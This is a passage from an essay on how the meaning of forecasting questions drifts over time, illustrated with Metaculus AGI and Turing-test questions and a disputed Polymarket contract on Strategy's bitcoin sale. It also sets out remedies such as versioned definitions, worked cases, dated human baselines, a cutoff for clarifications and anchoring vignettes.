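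The company behind the judge may have a stake in the ruling. A developer that wants to advertise a victory over human experts could adjust a hosted model's instructions without telling anyone. The bias could also go the other way, since developers train models to be modest about their abilities. A platform can check for either bias by swapping the labels. For the question about professional forecasters, it would ask the model whether bots that finished 0.26 points behind the professionals are as good as the professionals, and then whether professionals who finished 0.26 points behind the bots are as good as the bots. If the answers differ, the model is applying a different standard to AI.

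Even a model that passed this test would have to choose one of the seven readings of the $10 million question, and it could write a persuasive explanation for any of them. Several models might all choose the same reading with high confidence. Under Kota's rule, the question would then count as easy and never go to a person. It would be safer to ask each model to list the readings it can find before trading opens, and have the author choose one. If the author chose the ten-bot team's score, a model could give the verdict for a few cents.

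## How the meaning of a question drifts, and what holds it still

A question's author can choose one reading before trading opens, but people may understand the question differently years later. They may have come to expect more of AI, or the people AI competes with may have changed. A test named in the question may no longer exist, or someone may have altered the question's text.

### Four sources of drift

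Once a machine can do something, people tend to stop counting it as a sign of intelligence. This is called the AI effect. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) summarises an essay by the writer Deni Ellis Béchard, who suggests that someone from 1995 might consider today's AI superhuman. When GPT-4.5 convinced people in a Turing test that it was human, hardly anyone reported it. Questions without a fixed test are the most vulnerable to this shift in standards. One trader in Manifold's market on AGI before 2026 assumed that it would resolve yes only once ordinary people could not deny that AGI existed. But ordinary people now use chatbots, and they probably expect more of AGI than they did in 2020.

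Sometimes standards rise for a good reason. A five-minute chat once looked like a hard test, and chatbots showed that it wasn't. That changed what we know about the test, but anyone who predicted that a machine would pass it was still right. Standards can also fall. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". Both men lead companies that profit from the claim, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

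The people in a comparison change too, partly because they now use AI. Suppose bots start 20 points per question behind a group of professionals and gain 10 points a year. If the professionals never change, the bots catch up in two years. If the professionals gain 8 points a year by using the same bots, catching up takes ten years. A professional who can read a bot's forecast before answering should rarely do much worse than the bot, so bots might never clearly outscore that group, however good they become.

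A test or source can also disappear, as the Papers With Code tables did, and the resolver then has to find a substitute that forecasters never saw.

Clarifications are easier to trace because they are written down and usually dated. People traded on *AGI When?*, a Manifold market that depends on a long Turing test, even though they had been told that its criteria were "still in draft form" and might change to match the spirit of the question.

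### The first "weakly general AI"

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus forecasters when someone would build, test and announce such a system. The question opened in January 2020 and can stay open until 2200. Its original text, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires a single system that can do four things:

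- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses common sense to test what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
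- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified enough to explain its exam answers or report on its progress in the game, which rules out four separate programs joined together. It can qualify through a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from its developers. If people disagree, the author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote, an arrangement that could work in 2026 but hardly in 2200.

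In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, counted three of the four conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test condition, GPT-3 the Winograd condition and GPT-4 the SAT condition, which left only the Atari game.

That count is a reasonable list of what AI can do, but it credits three different models, and the question requires a single system. A newer model can presumably do everything these three could, but someone still has to demonstrate it or say so on the developer's behalf. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is another obstacle, because laboratories rarely publish that data and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten. Copies of the question from 2026 no longer include that limit. Removing it makes the question easier to resolve, but people who forecast under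 the original text were predicting something harder.

The Turing test is the weakest of the three claims. Participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but a trader in *AGI When?* noted that the test lasted only five minutes. In the 2018 Loebner finals, each of four judges questioned a bot and a human for 25 minutes, and a bot had to fool at least two judges to win silver. If GPT-4.5 could keep up its 73% for that long, it would pass about 94% of the time. If practised judges cut its success rate to 30%, it would pass only 35% of the time. The word "reliably" is a problem here too, because judges facing a perfect imitation of a human would have to guess, and it would pass only 69% of the time (11 cases out of 16).

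A judge can also expose most commercial chatbots by asking for something they refuse to provide, such as instructions for a chemical weapon. The condition therefore depends partly on whether anyone wants to build a system that pretends to be human.

Current AI may be able to meet the Atari condition if someone tries it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions. This suggests that 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* is a modest target, though it doesn't prove that Astra could finish the game, which also demands quick reactions.

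According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI by 2050 when the question was new, then by October 2042, and later by January 2026. By October 2025 the median forecast had slipped to October 2027. In mid-2026 Metaculus still listed the question as open, with about 1,800 forecasters and a median of 3 September 2027. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports Mollick's remark that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT.

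AI improved enormously over that period, so the later date probably reflects the tests more than the state of AI. Laboratories have little reason to revive a defunct contest or teach a model a game from 1984. When a reader of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) asked why people were still forecasting weak AGI after GPT-4, someone replied that they were forecasting "these specific resolution criteria".

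### Questions about the "silver" Turing test

Several Metaculus questions had relied on the Loebner Prize or a similar test, but the prize dropped its judges in 2019 and then ended.

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) was about the medal itself. It opened on 24 September 2021, and Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous 33 days later, when only five people had forecast. Closing it early was sensible because nobody was offering the medal, and those five people could otherwise have waited until 2025 for a resolution.

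Metaculus asked a broader question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, and 791 forecasters put the chance at 60%. In December 2024 the question was closed to new forecasts but had not yet been resolved.

A third question, Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), is about how long AGI will take to arrive after that. In October 2025 it was still open, with an estimate of 1.3 years from 41 forecasters. If nobody ever runs a silver test, the waiting time has no starting date, and the question can't be answered even if AGI arrives.

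### Whether Strategy sold bitcoin in time

People had years to notice the drift in the weakly general AI question, but the accepted meaning of a Polymarket contract about the company Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy) changed within hours.

The contract, one of a series with different dates, would resolve yes if Strategy "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 pm Eastern time on 31 May 2026. The main sources for resolving it were information from the company and public blockchain records, with a consensus of credible reporting as a backup. On 1 June Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May.

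Cross (2026), in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, reports that the price of Yes rose to 81 cents within hours of the filing. Polymarket then added a note, dated 1 June, saying that no source had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe and that later confirmation "does not qualify". The price fell almost to zero. Traders twice challenged a proposed No, UMA's token holders voted, and the contract resolved No. The versions ending on 30 June and 31 December had already resolved Yes.

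Traders holding Yes argued that the rules set a deadline for selling but none for disclosure. One of them, willo2, who said he had lost $500,000, added that if the company had to disclose a sale by 31 May, the market should have closed that night, but trading continued. His argument is weak, because Polymarket contracts often trade past their deadlines while people wait for a verdict. He also suspected that insiders had sold to people like him before the note appeared, but Cross reports no evidence of this.

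Polymarket gave no argument beyond its note and did not respond to Cross's request for comment. A reasonable argument for No would be that a market needs a date after which new evidence can't change the outcome. Otherwise, a company could disclose a sale a year later and overturn the result of a contract that had already paid out.

Yes was still the better reading. A market needs a deadline for evidence, but the original rules didn't set it at the same minute as the deadline for the sale. Companies normally report a sale after making it, so under Polymarket's interpretation a sale late on 31 May could almost never have counted. A resolver applying the text on the day the contract opened would probably have allowed at least a day for the sale to be reported.

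According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), the whole dispute was about whether "selling in May" also meant disclosing the sale in May. The Yes verdicts on the later versions don't settle this, since both the sale and the disclosure came before 30 June.

### Definitions with version numbers

A question's author can guard against changes to a definition by citing a specific version of it. Parallel, the company behind the 2019 resolution council, published a set of versioned definitions in *The AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019). An author tags the question with a version number, such as 0.3.0, and that version's definitions apply even if the dictionary later changes. Authors who want a different meaning for a word mark it with a caret (^).

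The dictionary calls a job "automatable" once a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times that employee's cost. It lists elevator operators as an example as of 2019 and ambulance drivers as a non-example. This is much clearer than asking whether AI can do someone's job, but the median employee of 2030 will probably use AI, which would raise the standard a machine has to meet even if the wording stays the same.

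A good definition can take many hours to write, but authors can reuse it. If one takes 20 hours and authors use it in 40 questions, that comes to half an hour per question. The saving depends on people adopting the dictionary, and its latest listed release is still version 0.3.0. There seems to be no evidence on whether questions that cited it led to fewer disputes. Authors who use the dictionary should paste the definition into the question, because the dictionary's website could disappear too.

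### Worked cases and precedents

An author can also list a few borderline cases at the start and give the verdict for each. The Strategy contract needed only one: "A sale in May that the company reports in June counts." For the weakly general AI question, the author could have said whether separate models from the same developer count as one system, and what happens if nobody runs a Loebner-style test.

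Worked cases help guard against rising standards because they record what the question's author considered good enough at the time. They take perhaps an hour to write and a few minutes for each forecaster to read. They can't cover a case that nobody imagined, though a resolver can often reason from the most similar worked case. Nobody seems to have compared dispute rates for similar questions with and without worked cases, though a platform that opens thousands of markets could easily do so.

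Precedents, such as the earlier ruling on Zelenskyy's outfit, serve a similar purpose, using real disputes. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* collects such rulings so that newcomers can learn what experienced voters already know. It advises interpreting a market as a reasonable participant would have understood it at launch. In a market on whether somebody ate a sandwich, for example, a hot dog shouldn't count, even if it fits some technical definition.

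The guide also covers the problem in the Strategy contract, but its rulings support both sides. In earthquake markets, the quake has to happen before the deadline, but the official record can appear up to a week later. In markets on executive orders, an order must appear in the US government's Federal Register by noon on the following day, or the market resolves No even if the president signed it in time. The earthquake rule favours Yes on Strategy, while the executive-order rule is better for No, but it still allows 12 hours, and a filing on the morning of 1 June would have met it.

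The guide acknowledges that voters settle questions inconsistently. The rules for questions about a Detroit motor race and New York's Democratic mayoral primary both allowed a consensus of credible reporting, but voters insisted on official results for the race and accepted news reports for the primary.

Precedents can also spread drift. The guide's editors update it to match the voters' current habits, so a trader who relied on a ruling in January may find a different one in June. A contract could prevent this by adopting the precedents as they stood the day it opened, but someone would have to keep dated copies, and traders would have thousands more words to read.

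### Keeping a record of human performance

If a question compares AI with people, someone can test the people at the start and save the results. ARC Prize had roughly 500 members of the public play its games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and recorded the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Leaving out people who gave up probably makes this baseline somewhat better than a typical player's performance. The baseline will stay the same even if everyone later plays with an AI assistant.

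The baseline fixes only the human side of the comparison. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Anyone writing a question with a 90% threshold would therefore also have to specify which software counts.

A saved baseline doesn't work as well for forecasting, because each season has new questions. An organiser can't directly compare professionals' answers from 2024 with a bot's answers about 2027, which is why the Forecasting Research Institute had to extrapolate and why Good Judgment objected. An organiser could instead recruit people every season and forbid them to use AI. If ten professionals spend half an hour on each of 100 questions at $100 an hour, that costs $50,000 a season. It is also hard to check whether they follow the rule, and professionals who normally work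 with AI may forecast worse without it. Evidence is missing on how much difference AI help makes to professional forecasters, but an organiser could measure this by randomly assigning half of them to work without it.

For the $10 million contract on AI and professional forecasters, the simplest solution is to define the opponents as Metaculus's professionals in summer 2026, under that season's rules. A 2030 version would have to state whether the professionals may use AI, because that could easily matter more than a margin of a few points.

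### A cutoff for clarifications

Platforms need to allow some clarifications, because question authors make mistakes, but they can set a date after which the text is final. If Polymarket had stopped clarifying the Strategy contract when the deadline for a sale passed, UMA's voters might still have chosen No, but they would have decided from the original rules alone, without Polymarket telling them to choose it.

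Polymarket already has a rule that clarifications can't change a question's fundamental intent, but the rule is hard to enforce because Polymarket both writes the clarifications and judges the intent. A rule based on a date would be easier to enforce, because anyone can check a date.

A cutoff causes a problem when someone finds a real gap late, because the resolver then has to interpret the text without help or annul the question. A platform that only keeps scores can instead score forecasts from before and after a clarification against separate verdicts. A market can't do this, because a contract bought before the clarification is interchangeable with one bought after it.

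It would help to know how often clarifications arrive after the event deadline. Nechepurenko found that most of those on Polymarket came before anyone had proposed an answer, but so did the note on Strategy, so this count doesn't measure how many came after the deadline. A platform could also check whether its clarifications favour one side. If prices are well calibrated, markets trading at 81 cents just before a decisive clarification should resolve Yes about 81% of the time. One surprising No would be consistent with that, but a long run of them would suggest that staff were changing what questions meant.

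### Measuring how far standards have moved

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (Gary King and colleagues, 2004) describes a survey method for comparing people who use the same words differently. Respondents rate themselves on a scale, then rate several imaginary people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes on the same scale. Since everyone reads the same vignettes, differences in those ratings show how differently people use the scale.

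In one of their studies, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexicans had competitive elections. But many of the Chinese respondents also rated themselves below an imaginary person with almost no influence. When the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with their ratings of the imaginary people in the vignettes, Mexico ranked higher than China.

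The same method could adjust for rising standards in judgments about AI. Suppose the question is whether AI can do a remote worker's job, and the criteria require an average panel rating of at least 4 out of 5. A panel rates three imaginary systems when the question opens in 2026. In 2032, a new panel rates the same three systems and the best real one.

| System | Rating in 2026 | Rating in 2032 |
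|---|---|---|
| Answers customers' emails but passes a fifth of them to a person | 2 | 1 |
| Does a junior programmer's tasks, with help from a manager once a day | 4 | 3 |
| Runs a small project for three months without help | 5 | 4 |
| Best real system | | 3 |

The real system's rating of 3 would mean No on its own. But the judges put it level with the imaginary programmer, which was rated 4 by the standards of 2026, so the adjusted verdict is Yes. With three vignettes, a system can fall in one of seven positions: below all three, level with one of them, between two neighbours, or above all three. The criteria can specify in advance which positions count as Yes.

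The method relies on two assumptions. The first, called response consistency, is that judges apply the same standard to the imaginary systems as to the real one. A judge who has bet on No could violate this by rating the real system harshly and the others generously. The second, called vignette equivalence, is that judges in both years understand the descriptions in the same way. "A junior programmer's tasks" may mean something different in 2032 if junior programmers spend their days supervising AI, so the descriptions should list actual tasks.

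Twenty judges spending 15 minutes in each of the two years would need only ten hours in total. The more serious obstacle is that the evidence for vignettes comes from surveys on subjects such as health and politics, and nobody seems to have tried them on forecasting questions. A platform could first try them on questions it has already resolved, by asking new judges to rate both old AI systems and a fixed set of descriptions.

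Vignettes would add little to the $10 million contract if its criteria specified the ten-bot team's score and a margin, since a gap in points means the same thing in any year. They would be more useful if the contract also required AI to forecast on a "broad enough" range of questions. The author could describe three sets of questions, from share prices alone to a mix of wars, elections and court cases, and the judges would say which set the real contest most resembled.
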